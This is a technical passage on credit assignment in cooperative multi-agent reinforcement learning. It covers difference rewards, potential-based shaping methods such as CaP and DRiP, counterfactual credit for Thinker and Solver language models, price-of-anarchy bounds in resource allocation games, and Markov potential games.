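Each later term compares the agent's action with the average of its own actions in the same state, so it is zero on average, and only the current step's reward remains in the expected update. An agent that opens the door half the time gets −0.5 for opening it and 0.5 for leaving it closed, and nothing for the second step either way, so it learns to leave the door closed.

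Castellini and colleagues could easily have missed this problem in their experiments, because neither of their two tasks has an obvious counterpart to the door, where the team gives up reward now to get more later. In one task, agents spread out over landmarks on a grid, and moving closer to an uncovered landmark is rewarded immediately. In the other, predators earn a reward whenever the prey is within one cell of any of them.

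Agents with the exact reward function learned good policies in both tasks at every team size. In the landmark task, Dr.ReinforceR matched them with three agents and did worse than them in larger teams, though it still beat COMA. In the predator task, Dr.ReinforceR stayed close to the agents with the exact reward function. COMA with five or eight agents did worse in that task than agents that learned independently from the shared reward.

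Castellini and colleagues traced part of this to prediction errors. A counterfactual requires estimates for actions that the agents rarely take, which seldom appear in the training data. On randomly chosen states and actions, the reward network's errors grew with team size in the landmark task but stayed low in the predator task. COMA's critic generally made larger errors, especially in the landmark task.

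### An evolutionary analysis

Colby and Tumer (2015), in *A Replicator Dynamics Analysis of Difference Evaluation Functions*, ask when difference rewards make agents more likely to choose the best joint action. They model two agents that update their action probabilities each round, multiplying each action's probability by that action's expected reward and dividing by the average reward over all the agent's actions. To compute an agent's difference reward, they subtract the average reward over its possible actions, then add the largest reward in the game to keep the values positive.

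The theorem applies when the best action currently earns less than average, as a0 does early in the climbing game. In that case, that action's probability after the next round is higher with difference rewards than with G.

The proof relies on the difference reward adding the same positive number A to every action's expected reward in any given round. Suppose the best action has a probability of 0.1 and an expected reward of 2 under G, the average expected reward is 4, and A is 6. The action's probability falls to 0.1 × 2/4 = 0.05 with G, but only to 0.1 × (2 + 6)/(4 + 6) = 0.08 with difference rewards.

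By the same arithmetic, difference rewards slow learning once the best action earns more than average. If it earns 8, its probability doubles with G but rises by only 40% with difference rewards. Adding a constant to G would have the same effect, so the theorem shows that selection is slower, but it doesn't show an advantage specific to counterfactual credit. Slower selection can still help because it gives the partner more time to find the matching action before the best action dies out.

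### Groups of agents and teams of language models

Removing one agent at a time can misstate what a group achieves. Suppose a team earns 10 for carrying a fridge, which takes three agents. Each of the three receives a difference reward of 10, but if a fourth agent could have replaced any one of them, each receives 0. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao and Xie, 2025) extends COMA's baseline to such cases with a method called MACA. It separately averages out the actions of one agent, of the whole team, and of the agents whose behaviour is most closely connected with that agent's, which an attention network identifies. MACA then combines the three averages using learned weights.

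All three averages are taken over the agent's own action, so the combined baseline does not depend on that action and leaves the expected update unchanged. MACA can make learning less noisy without changing the team's objective. Zhao and Xie report that MACA outperformed earlier methods on two StarCraft benchmarks, with larger gains on harder tasks.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, also use difference rewards to train two language models to solve mathematics problems together. A Thinker writes out its reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. Their method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer without the Thinker's text. The Thinker's credit is the joint score minus this solo score. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the Thinker gets 1 when it turns a wrong answer into a correct one, −1 when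 it does the reverse, and 0 when it makes no difference.

For the Thinker, this is a whole-episode counterfactual, because the Solver writes a new answer without the Thinker. Subtracting the solo score leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged as long as the solo answer does not depend on what the Thinker has just written. Li and colleagues ensure this by sampling the solo answer separately. The subtraction reduces noise only if the solo score is closer to the ideal baseline than 0 is, which Li and colleagues do not assume always holds. These results apply to the raw credit, which the program rescales before training.

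The Solver needs a different reward, because removing the Solver leaves no final answer to score. Li and colleagues give it a mixture of the joint and solo scores. This mixture is not a difference reward, so the alignment proof does not extend to the Solver.

They compared CCPO with a shared reward using GRPO, a common method for training language models on groups of sampled answers. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

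| Model | MATH500, shared | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

MATH500 contains 500 problems similar to those used in training, so the gains there are 5 to 11 more correct answers. Each figure comes from a single run, and chance produces an error of about two percentage points on a test of this size. The differences on AMC23, a set of competition problems, are larger, but CCPO scored higher in some comparisons and lower in others. When training used another method, GSPO, one model scored 84.4% on MATH500 with CCPO and 87.0% with the shared reward. CCPO also used more computation, because it must generate and check the solo answers.

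A further test suggests why the gains are small. When Li and colleagues removed the Thinker after training, accuracy on MATH500 fell by 4.6 points for the smallest model and by less than 2 points for the two others they tested. Without the Thinker, the Solver could still answer most of the problems it had answered correctly with it, and on those problems the Thinker's difference reward is 0. This credit is accurate, but it gives the Thinker little to learn from on most problems.

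## Combining difference rewards with potentials

Difference rewards filter out the noise that teammates cause, and potentials indicate which states are promising, but neither does both. Devlin and colleagues combined them in two ways in 2014.

*Counterfactual as Potential* (CaP) keeps the task reward and uses the counterfactual term as agent i's potential:

CaPᵢ = G(s, a, s′) + γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s), where Φᵢ(s) = G(s₋ᵢ)

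G(s₋ᵢ), the score of state s with agent i left out, can be used as the potential. Wherever this counterfactual is available, the designer doesn't have to construct a potential by hand or know which states are good.

*Difference Rewards incorporating Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (DRiP) starts from the difference reward and adds a potential that the designer writes by hand:

DRiPᵢ = G(s, a, s′) − G(s′₋ᵢ) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

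The first two terms are the difference reward, D.

### What each guarantee refers to

CaP applies potential-based shaping to G, so it keeps the equilibria of G by the theorem for changing potentials. DRiP applies potential-based shaping to D, so by the same proof it keeps the equilibria of D, which may differ from those of G.

DRiP and CaP lead to different behavior in the blocking example from the previous section. If the program computes D from the current state, the agent earns 9 for blocking the teammate and 0 for leaving the path free. With a starting potential of 2, DRiP changes these totals to 7 and −2, so the agent still blocks. CaP lowers the task returns, which are 9 for blocking and 10 for leaving the path free, by the same amount, so the agent leaves the path free.

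Difference rewards can alter a domain's equilibria, as they do in the blocking example. Devlin and colleagues infer this from the necessity theorem, but the theorem alone does not establish it. The theorem takes a fixed bonus and then chooses task rewards for which that bonus fails to preserve the equilibria, whereas the term that D subtracts changes with the task reward.

Mannion, Devlin and colleagues later proved, in *Reward shaping for knowledge-based multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*, that D never changes the order of an agent's immediate rewards within a state. The blocking example is consistent with this theorem. Blocking is worse by 1 in the first step, and collecting the prize is better in the second. The error appears only in the total over both steps, which the theorem doesn't cover.

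Devlin and colleagues recommend CaP for applications that need the guarantee and DRiP, which performed much better, for those that don't. Some later summaries don't distinguish the two methods. Bahrpeyma, for instance, says that combining potentials with difference rewards leaves the equilibria unchanged.

In the experiments, using the CaP potential inside DRiP typically did worse than using D alone. Devlin and colleagues explain that the two signals contain the same knowledge, so combining them adds noise but no information. The formulas show one way this happens. D subtracts G(s′₋ᵢ), while CaP adds γG(s′₋ᵢ). If γ is 1, these terms cancel and the agent receives G(s, a, s′) − G(s₋ᵢ), which subtracts what its teammates achieved one step ago instead of what they achieve now.

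### A crowded beach

The first test was a beach with five sections, where 100 agents each choose to move one section left, move one section right or stay. Half start on one section and half on another. Each section is scored like a night in the bar problem, so the ideal number of visitors is seven. The best arrangement puts seven agents on each of four sections and crowds the other 72 onto the fifth, for a total score of about 10.3. Spreading out evenly scores about 5.7.

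Devlin and colleagues trained the agents with Q-learning for 20,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 30 times. The hand-made potential gave each agent a potential of 10 in its assigned section. They assigned seven agents to each of four sections and 72 to the middle one, so the potential practically contained the solution.

In the version with one move per episode, local rewards did poorly, G did better, and D did better still. CaP improved on G, but G with the hand-made potential beat CaP. DRiP did best and converged 23.8 times faster than D. A method counts as converged at the first ten consecutive episodes that all score within 5% of the average over the final 150.

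The speed-up is plausible given how the potential works. With γ = 0.9, an agent gains 0.9 × 10 = 9 by ending up on its assigned section, then loses 10 in an extra step at the end of the episode. At the learning rate of 0.1, a Q-learner needs dozens of visits before its estimates fully reflect that loss. Until then, the potential biases the agent toward its assigned section.

Once the potential's influence has faded, the underlying reward has to keep the agents in the best arrangement. An agent that then leaves a section of seven for the crowded one lowers the team's score by only about 0.03. The agent can detect this loss with the difference reward D, which removes the noise from all the other sections, but in the team reward G the loss is mixed with the effects of 99 teammates. This probably explains why the same potential worked better with D than with G.

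Devlin and colleagues also tried three other potentials in the one-move version:

- *Middle* gives every agent a potential of 10 on the middle section. It was the best of the four potentials when added to G, even though it contains less detail than the individual assignments.
- *Spread* assigns 20 agents to each section, which is far from the best arrangement.
- *Overcrowd All* gives a potential of 10 on any section with 8 to 13 visitors. No section has that many in the best arrangement, and this potential lowered the final performance of agents trained on either G or D.

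DRiP was less sensitive than G to the choice of potential. Even with the harmful potential, DRiP ended up performing about as well as G did with G's best potential.

In the second version, the agents made five moves per episode and γ was 1. The individual assignments now helped G much less, and CaP did better than they did. DRiP was again the best. A potential that works well with G in one version of a task can lose most of its benefit after a small change, which is a reason to generate potentials automatically.

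### Watching points on a grid

The second domain had only four agents but many more states. The agents start near the centre of a grid, and four points of interest lie near the corners. Three points are worth 1, and one, chosen at random for each run, is worth 5. An agent within two cells of a point earns the point's full value, and an agent up to ten cells away earns that value divided by the squared distance. Only the best observation of each point counts towards G, so the agents should spread out.

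This time the hand-made potential was the agent's distance from the centre, which encourages agents to explore outwards but doesn't indicate where the points are or which one is valuable.

On a 10-by-10 grid with 50 steps per episode, CaP again beat G, and DRiP beat everything else. Local rewards, which credit each agent for its own observations regardless of its teammates, did as well as D. Agents seldom interfere with each other here, so pursuing their own reward does little harm.

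On a 100-by-100 grid, episodes lasted 250 steps, 5% of actions failed, and the agents could tell only which 10-by-10 block they were in. Plain local rewards now beat D. One likely reason is that D rewards discoveries less often. When two agents watch the same point from the same distance, both receive the full local reward for it, but each receives a difference reward of 0 because either could leave without lowering the score.

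Adding the distance potential to D raised performance by 196% and made DRiP the best method again. The points are visible only from within ten cells, so without the potential, an agent starting near the centre can wander for a long time with no change in its reward. The potential supplied the missing gradient. Devlin and colleagues note that difference rewards work best when the task reward changes gradually everywhere, and they expect the same of CaP and DRiP.

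### Did the faster method give anything up?

DRiP appears to give up a stronger guarantee for faster learning, but neither test domain could show any harm from the weaker guarantee. In both, each agent chooses its moves based only on its own position, and no agent uses anything up or changes where its teammates can go. An agent therefore can't influence its own counterfactual term, even at later steps. Under these conditions, D has the same equilibria as G, and DRiP preserves them.

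Comparing CaP with DRiP also mixes two differences, because only DRiP uses the designer's knowledge. The fairer comparison is between DRiP and G with the same hand-made potential, and DRiP performed better in both versions of both domains. The equilibria were the same, so the advantage must come from the better credit signal and not from relaxing the guarantee. DRiP keeps the equilibria of G if agents cannot influence their own counterfactuals or if the designer computes D over whole episodes.

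CaP's advantage over G is harder to explain. In the grid worlds, an agent's potential is the score of its teammates' observations, which its own moves don't affect. The shaping reward is therefore the same whatever the agent does, so it doesn't indicate which actions are better. But it does change the level of the rewards. If the teammates' score stays at C, the shaping reward is 0.9C − C = −0.1C at each step. All estimates started at −1, and Müller and Kudenko showed experimentally that exploration can depend strongly on the gap between rewards and starting estimates. CaP may have helped by changing this gap, but the grid-world experiments don't test that.

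Mannion and colleagues later compared D with shaped versions of G on a beach problem with one move and two goals. The goals were to keep sections neither too empty nor too crowded, and to balance two types of visitor within them. An arrangement was a best compromise if no other arrangement did better on one goal without doing worse on the other, and the study counted how many of these the agents found over 50 runs. In teams of 50, agents using D found all 12, and agents using G with the *Middle* potential found 10. In teams of 100, agents using D found 16 of 19, and agents using shaped G found none. Agents using unshaped G found none at either size. The potential helped, but it did not replace the need to remove noise from the reward as the team grew.

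### Later tests with deep learners

Later work with neural networks has built more on CaP's idea of deriving a potential from a counterfactual than on DRiP's hand-made potential. Ayvaz, Cheng and Hao (2023), in *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, trained simulated cars to provoke collisions with a self-driving car to find its weaknesses. Their potential is the future reward the other cars could expect if one car disappeared, and a second network learns to predict this reward.

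Ayvaz and colleagues tested the trained cars from 10,000 random starting positions. The score was the number of collisions with the self-driving car, minus two for each collision between the attacking cars. Many of the shaped agents scored around 5,800, and the rest scored close to the agents with local rewards. Shaped agents and agents with local rewards both did much better than agents with the shared reward. Ayvaz and colleagues call the advantage of shaping over local rewards mild and note that results varied between trained agents. Their published algorithm has no step that sets the potential to 0 at the end of an episode, so the preservation theorem does not strictly apply.

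Li, Xie and Lu (2022), in *Difference Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, studied the trade between credit and the guarantee more directly. They shape the reward r with a counterfactual average:

r̃ᵢ = r(s, a) + γE[r(s′, a′)] − E[r(s, a)]

Each E averages over agent i's possible actions and holds its teammates' actions fixed. After the terms cancel, the return is lower only by the current step's average. That average does not depend on the action the agent chose, so the expected policy gradient stays the same.

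However, this shaping corrects for teammates' noise only in the current step. Repeating it extends the correction to later steps, and in the limit the reward becomes the difference reward. But the agent's current action can influence those later averages, so the gradient generally changes from the second repetition on. Li and colleagues control this tradeoff with a number β between 0 and 1. The learner subtracts β times the average for the current step, β² times the average for the next, and so on. Setting β to 0 gives the shared reward, and setting it to 1 gives difference rewards.

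In the door example from the previous section, opening the door reduces the team's reward by 1 and lets a teammate collect 10 in the next step. With β = 0, opening the door correctly looks 9 better than leaving it closed. With β = 1, opening it looks 1 worse. With β = 0.9, the difference is −1 + 10 × (1 − 0.81) = 0.9, so the agent still learns to open the door, but from a much weaker signal.

The best β in the experiments depended on the task:

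- In a game with 16 agents and 16 steps, only one agent's action mattered at each step and no action affected later rewards. The gradient was then unchanged for every β, and larger values did better.
- In three tasks where agents had to move into position, β = 1 learned quickly at first but usually finished below β = 0.95, and sometimes below β = 0.
- In battles from the video game StarCraft, β = 1 was unstable and did poorly. The best values were 0.6 on hard maps and 0.3 on the hardest.

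The positioning tasks are the clearest evidence that plain difference rewards can speed up early learning but worsen the final result. The StarCraft results are less clear because the method also has to learn the reward function with a network. Li and colleagues attribute most of the problems there to the network's errors, which would hurt performance even if the gradient were unchanged.

*Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) avoids the compromise by using expected returns in the counterfactual instead of immediate rewards. Its potential is the return the team can expect given the teammates' current actions, averaged over the agent's own action. At each step, the learner adds the discounted next potential to the task reward and subtracts the current one. Over a full episode, all the potentials cancel except the first,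 which does not depend on the agent's chosen action. The policy gradient is therefore correct on average, and later rewards still count in full. In practice, the learner usually gives distant steps less weight to reduce noise, which lets errors in the estimated potential affect the gradient.

Kim and colleagues tested this on six StarCraft-style battles and six movement tasks in which separate agents control the joints of a simulated robot. They ran each task five times. Trained only on fresh data, their method beat the shared signal in all 12 tasks and their own implementation of Li and colleagues' method in 11. In a battle of ten units against eleven, it won 47.5% of the time, compared with 36.4% for the shared signal and 25.0% for Li and colleagues' method. A version that also reused older data did far better on some maps, raising the win rate from 8.8% to 93.7% on one, but that gain comes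 from reusing data, not from the counterfactual.

A further test suggests that accurate credit is not enough by itself. Kim and colleagues made one of three agents stop at random 5% of the time and measured how much each method penalised it compared with its teammates. COMA, which uses a similar counterfactual but estimates returns from one step at a time, singled out the faulty agent more clearly than Li and colleagues' method did. But COMA won only 41% of battles, against 57% for Li and colleagues' method and 54% for the shared signal, which cannot single out any agent.

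## How bad the worst equilibrium can be

Potential-based shaping and difference rewards both leave a team's poor equilibria in place. In utility design ("utility" is the economist's word for an agent reward), the designer assumes that the learners may end up in any equilibrium and chooses the agent rewards so that even the worst one is good. The price of anarchy measures how good that worst equilibrium is. Because it covers a whole class of games, a designer can compute the guarantee before knowing which game the agents will face.

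The class needs enough structure to analyse. Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, study agents that each choose once, from a list of options, which resources to use. A resource r has a value vᵣ, and the task reward is

G = Σᵣ vᵣ w(nᵣ)

where nᵣ is the number of agents using r. The function w describes how a resource's yield depends on that number, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. In a coverage problem, such as pointing cameras at areas, a second camera on the same area adds nothing, so w(j) = 1 for every j of 1 or more.

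The designer picks a payment function f, and each agent receives vᵣ f(nᵣ) for every resource it uses. The designer knows w and the largest possible number of agents, n, but has to fix f without knowing the resources, their values or the agents' options. Three rules matter here:

- *Marginal contribution* pays f(j) = w(j) − w(j−1). This is the difference reward with absence as the default.
- *Equal share* pays f(j) = w(j)/j. It is the only rule whose payments always add up to G.
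- The *optimal rule* is whichever f gives the highest price of anarchy for the given w and n.

Every choice of f produces a potential game. Its potential, the function that tracks the agents' gains, is the sum over resources of vᵣ[f(1) + … + f(nᵣ)]. Agents who improve their rewards one at a time therefore end at a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises. The potential equals G under marginal contribution but generally differs from G under the other two rules, so those rules do not guarantee alignment.

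### Marginal contribution guarantees half

Paccagnan and Marden (2018), in the second part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, derive the exact price of anarchy of marginal contribution when returns diminish, meaning that each further agent on a resource adds no more than the one before. It is 1/(1 + M), where M is the largest value, over j from 1 to n − 1, of

min(j, n−j) × [2w(j) − w(j−1) − w(j+1)] / w(j)

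The term in square brackets is the drop in added value from the j-th agent to the next. In a coverage problem, the first agent adds 1 and the second adds 0, so the term is 2 − 0 − 1 = 1 at j = 1. It is 0 for every larger j. M is therefore 1, and the price of anarchy is 1/2.

A game with two agents attains this bound. Agent 1 chooses between resources A and B, each worth 1. Agent 2 chooses between A and a resource C worth 0. The best outcome has agent 1 on B and agent 2 on A, for a task reward of 2. But agent 1 on A and agent 2 on C is an equilibrium with a task reward of only 1. Agent 1 contributes 1 on either A or B, so it gains nothing by moving. Agent 2 would contribute nothing by joining agent 1 on A, so it has no reason to move either.

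No equilibrium of a coverage game can earn less than half of G*, the best achievable task reward. At an equilibrium with task reward G, no agent would contribute more by switching alone to its part of the best joint choice. Summed over all agents, the current contributions are therefore at least as large as the contributions after these separate switches. The current contributions sum to at most G, because each counts only what that agent alone covers. The contributions after switching sum to at least the value that the best choice covers and the current one misses, which is at least G* − G. So G ≥ G* − G, which gives G ≥ G*/2.

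### Why paying for overlap can help

Equal share removes the bad equilibrium in the two-agent game. Agent 2 moves to A because it receives 1/2 for joining agent 1 there. Agent 1's payment then falls to 1/2, so it leaves for B, where it receives 1. Equal share thus pays agent 2 for a move that adds nothing to G by itself but leads agent 1 to move to B, which raises G.

The same reward rule can also keep too many agents on one resource. Suppose each of ten agents chooses between a shared resource worth 1 and a private resource worth 0.1. If all ten choose the shared resource, each receives 0.1 and gains nothing by switching. The task reward is then 1, but it would be 1.9 if one agent covered the shared resource and the other nine used their private ones. With n agents and private resources worth 1/n, the ratio of the equilibrium reward to the best possible reward is 1/(2 − 1/n), which falls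 towards 1/2 as the team grows. Having every agent on the shared resource would not be an equilibrium under marginal contribution, which gives an agent nothing for using a resource that others already cover.

The designer therefore has to pay enough for overlap to dislodge badly placed agents, but too little to sustain crowds. For coverage rules that never pay more as a resource gets more crowded, with f(1) = 1, Paccagnan and Marden's formula shows the balance. The price of anarchy is 1/(1 + X), where X is the largest of the numbers

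j f(j) − f(j+1), for j from 1 to n − 1, and (n−1) f(n)

With two agents these are 1 − f(2) and f(2). Raising f(2) lowers the first and raises the second, so the best choice is f(2) = 1/2, which gives a price of anarchy of 2/3. For two agents, equal share is already optimal. In larger teams the optimal rule pays less for overlap than equal share does:

| Rule for coverage | f(1), f(2), f(3), f(4) in large teams | Guarantee, n = 2 | n = 3 | Large n |
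|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Equal share | 1, 0.5, 0.333, 0.25 | 0.667 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Optimal | 1, 0.418, 0.254, 0.180 | 0.667 | 0.636 | 0.632 |

The limit of 0.632 is 1 − 1/e. Under the optimal rule for large teams, j f(j) − f(j+1) equals 0.582 for every j, so no kind of bad game is worse than the others.

This improvement in the worst case means giving up the guarantee, which an aligned reward always provides, that the best outcome is an equilibrium. Suppose two agents can both use a resource worth 1, and one of them also has a private resource worth 0.4. With difference rewards, the agents always end up using both resources, for a total of 1.4. Under equal share or the large-team optimal rule, the agent on the private resource gains by joining the other, because it would receive 0.5 or 0.418 respectively, instead of 0.4. The total then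 falls to 1, and the best outcome is no longer an equilibrium.

### Finding the optimal rule

For a general w, the worst game is hard to guess. Paccagnan and colleagues turn the search for it into a linear program (an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints), which a computer can solve quickly.

They first note that an agent needs only two options in the worst case, its choice in the bad equilibrium and its choice in the best outcome. Each resource then has a type (a, x, b): a agents use it only in the equilibrium, b only in the best outcome, and x in both. A game reduces to the total value θ(a, x, b) of the resources of each type. The program maximises the best outcome's task reward,

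Σ w(b+x) θ(a, x, b)

while fixing the equilibrium's task reward at 1 and requiring that the agents together gain nothing by switching:

Σ [a f(a+x) − b f(a+x+1)] θ(a, x, b) ≥ 0

The price of anarchy is 1 divided by the maximum. In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own action. The calculation uses only the sum of these conditions, but Paccagnan and colleagues prove that the bound is still exact, because they can turn any solution into a game with the same ratio.

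A second linear program finds the best f. It has n + 1 unknowns and about 2n² constraints, so the designer can solve it for any known w.

Paccagnan and Marden tested the rules on 100,000 random problems in which ten vehicles each choose between two of eleven targets. A vehicle destroys its target with probability 0.8. They searched every game exhaustively for its worst equilibrium:

| Rule | Guarantee | Worst ratio found |
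|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0.556 | 0.715 |
| Equal share | 0.568 | 0.744 |
| Optimal | 0.688 | 0.802 |

The optimal rule also left fewer games below any given ratio up to 0.95, so tuning for the worst case did not harm typical cases in these games. In a second test, 100 stations chose which of 1,000 data items to store, and the optimal rule beat equal share both on average and in the worst case. The stations took turns choosing their exact best response and settled within 11 rounds. These experiments test the quality of the equilibria, but they don't show whether agents that learn from noisy rewards would reach them.

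### When some agents cannot observe others

Computing the payment f(nᵣ) requires a count of every agent on the resource. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (Singh and Brown, 2026) lets each agent's payment depend only on the agents it can observe. For coverage, Singh and Brown prove that if even one agent cannot observe one other agent, no payment rule guarantees more than 1/2.

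For example, suppose agent 1 can use only resource A, while agent 2 can use A or B, each worth 1, and cannot observe agent 1. Agent 2 sees itself as alone on either resource, so its own reward is the same for both, and it is an equilibrium for both agents to use A. The task reward is then 1, whatever f is, but would be 2 if agent 2 used B.

Marginal contribution still achieves 1/2 as long as at least one agent in every pair observes the other. Communication failures of this kind don't reduce its guarantee, but they eliminate the optimal rule's advantage. More severe failures lower the best guarantee, which is 1/(1 + k) when k agents observe nobody and the rest observe everyone. With three such agents in a team of ten, it is 1/4, and marginal contribution again achieves it.

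Coverage is an extreme case because a second agent adds nothing. Singh and Brown also computed the guarantee for w(j) = j^0.75, where extra agents still add a good deal, and it stayed above 1/2 even when no agent could observe any other. The rule designed for full observation also remained close to the best possible after failures, though this is a numerical finding for particular networks, not a theorem.

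Partial observation can also remove the pure equilibria that these bounds describe. Suppose three agents each choose between two resources worth 1. Agent 1 observes agent 2, agent 2 observes agent 3, and agent 3 observes agent 1. Under marginal contribution, each wants to avoid the resource used by the agent it observes. With only two resources, at least one agent always shares a resource with the agent it observes, so it wants to move. Every pair here contains an agent that observes the other, so the theorem's guarantee of 1/2 applies, but the game has no pure equilibrium for it to cover. Singh, Wesley and Brown (2025), in *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks*, acknowledge the same gap in an earlier version of the linear program.

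These limits concern the information used to compute the rewards. A designer who trains agents in a simulator can usually count the agents using each resource, even if the agents themselves observe little.

### Tasks that need several agents at once

Returns increase when agents achieve more together than apart, as when several robots lift a heavy object. Suppose each of n agents has a private resource worth 1 and can also join a shared resource worth 1. The task reward is n if all work alone and w(n) if all join the shared resource. The first agent to move there would be alone and receive f(1), the same as before, so staying apart is an equilibrium under every f. No rule can therefore guarantee more than n/w(n) of the best possible task reward. For ten agents and w(j) = j², that is 10/100, or one tenth.

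Paccagnan and Marden show that equal share attains this bound. Singh and Brown prove that the bound is the same for every observation network, and that a rule with no communication attains it by paying f(j) = 1 however many agents are present. Each agent then picks the option with the highest total value. If each chosen resource's value is counted once for every agent using it, the sum is therefore at least as high as in the best outcome. With increasing returns, G is never below this sum, and the best outcome's task reward is at most w(n)/n times its own sum.

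Rewarding agents for their marginal contribution gives a weaker guarantee than ignoring their teammates. Take two agents, w(2) = 4, and resources X and Y worth 1 and 3. If both agents are on X, the task reward is 4 and each agent's marginal contribution is 4 − 1 = 3. An agent that moved alone to Y would also contribute 3, so neither gains by moving. Together on Y they would score 12, so this equilibrium achieves 1/3 of the best task reward. The rule that ignores teammates sends both agents to Y and guarantees 1/2 in every such two-agent game. For ten agents with w(j) = j², Paccagnan and Marden's formula gives marginal contribution a guarantee of 1/19.

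So the best reward depends on whether the agents are substitutes or complements. In either case the designer has to know w, because the computed guarantee does not apply to a task with a different w. The model also assumes that only the number of agents on a resource matters, that the total yield is the sum of the resources' yields, and that no yield is negative. It therefore does not cover the climbing game, which has a penalty of 30 for a mismatch.

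### Do the bounds hold for agents that are still learning?

A price-of-anarchy bound applies only once the team has reached an equilibrium, which can take very long in a general resource game. But if every option consists of a single resource, agents that take turns choosing best responses reach one in at most n²m rounds, where m is the number of resources.

Some bounds survive without convergence. The usual method for proving them, called smoothness, looks for numbers λ and μ such that, for any two joint choices a and a*,

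Σᵢ Uᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ) ≥ λG(a*) − μG(a)

Here Uᵢ is agent i's reward. If the agents' rewards never sum to more than G, the price of anarchy is at least λ/(1 + μ). The earlier proof for marginal contribution has this form, with λ = μ = 1. Tim Roughgarden's 2015 theorem extends any bound proved this way to the average outcome of no-regret learners, which in the long run do at least as well as if they had repeated their best single action throughout. Garrido-Merchán stresses the theorem's practical value.

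For coverage, however, no smoothness argument can prove a guarantee above 1/2 for teams of unlimited size. The higher figure of 1 − 1/e comes from earlier work on coverage games, and Paccagnan and Marden's formula reproduces it only for pure equilibria. They leave open whether it extends to the average behaviour of no-regret learners. A designer who doubts that the agents will settle into a pure equilibrium therefore has a lower but firmer guarantee from marginal contribution or equal share.

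### From a single choice to a sequence

The resource games end after one choice. Their nearest counterpart for longer tasks is the Markov potential game, a stochastic game in which one function P of the agents' policies tracks every agent's gain in return:

Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) = P(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − P(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

The equation must hold from every state. A team in which everyone receives G meets this requirement, with the team's return as P. A difference reward computed over the whole episode satisfies the equation from the starting state.

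A game can be a potential game in every state without being a Markov potential game, as Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) show with an example in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*. Agent A receives 2 in the first state and 0 in the second, and agent B the reverse, whatever they do. Each state is a potential game because no action changes anyone's immediate reward. But the actions determine the next state. The pair stays in the same state if their actions match and switches if they differ. In the first state, A therefore wants to match and B wants to differ. Whatever actions they settle on there, one of them gains by changing, so no equilibrium exists without randomising. Every Markov potential game has an equilibrium without randomising, so this game is not a Markov potential game.

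The example also refutes a shortcut from Garrido-Merchán, which is to check that each agent's reward is a shared term plus a term that depends only on the state and that agent's action. The rewards here meet this condition, with a shared term of 0 and an individual term of 2 or 0 depending on the state, but the conclusion is still false. Difference rewards computed step by step have the same weakness. They make every state a potential game whose potential is the team's immediate reward, yet the agent in the blocking example gained 9 over the episode by lowering G.

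Checking each state is enough if the agents' actions do not affect which state comes next or if all agents receive the same reward.

For Markov potential games, Leonardos and colleagues prove that agents which all follow the gradient of their own returns come within ε of an equilibrium. The bound on the number of updates grows with 1/ε² if the gradients are exact and with 1/ε⁶ if the agents estimate them from samples, so halving ε multiplies it by 4 or 64. The bound for exact gradients also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵, which is ten billion at γ = 0.99. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing that learning does not cycle forever than for predicting training time. It also does not establish which equilibrium the agents approach.

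Chen, Zhang and Doan (2022), in *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient*, supply a bound on how bad that equilibrium can be. They carry smoothness over to stochastic games, with returns in place of rewards. Let V(π) be the sum of all agents' returns under the joint policy π. The game is smooth if, for any joint policies π and π*,

Σᵢ Vᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ) ≥ αV(π*) − βV(π)

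At an equilibrium π, no agent gains by switching to its part of the best policy π*, so V(π) is at least the left-hand side. Rearranging gives V(π) ≥ α/(1 + β) × V(π*).

It is hard to find tasks with useful values of α and β. Chen and colleagues give a sufficient condition that restricts both the rewards and the effect of one agent's policy on the states the team visits. Part of the condition is that, in every state, the rewards agents could get by deviating one at a time must sum to at most a fixed multiple of the team's current reward. If the current joint action earns 0 and one agent could earn a positive reward by deviating, no multiple is large enough. This excludes most tasks with rare rewards, where designers most want help. The bound also applies to the sum of the agents' rewards. When every agent receives G, this sum is a multiple of G, so the ratio is the same as for G. Difference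 rewards do not add up to a multiple of G, so the bound does not directly limit the loss in the task when agents receive them.

*Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics* (2023) analyses the price of anarchy for a narrower class, in which the agents' dynamics are decoupled. A way to bound the loss for given rewards thus carries over to sequential tasks. But the linear program that finds the best rewards relies on the resource structure and has no counterpart in these results.

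### Dividing the total: the Shapley value and the core

Equal share is a special case of the Shapley value, a rule for dividing what a group earns. If agents join the team one at a time, each can be credited with the amount it adds to the total when it joins. The Shapley value is an agent's average credit over all possible joining orders. When j agents cover the same resource, the first to join adds the resource's full value and the others add nothing, so each receives 1/j of that value on average.

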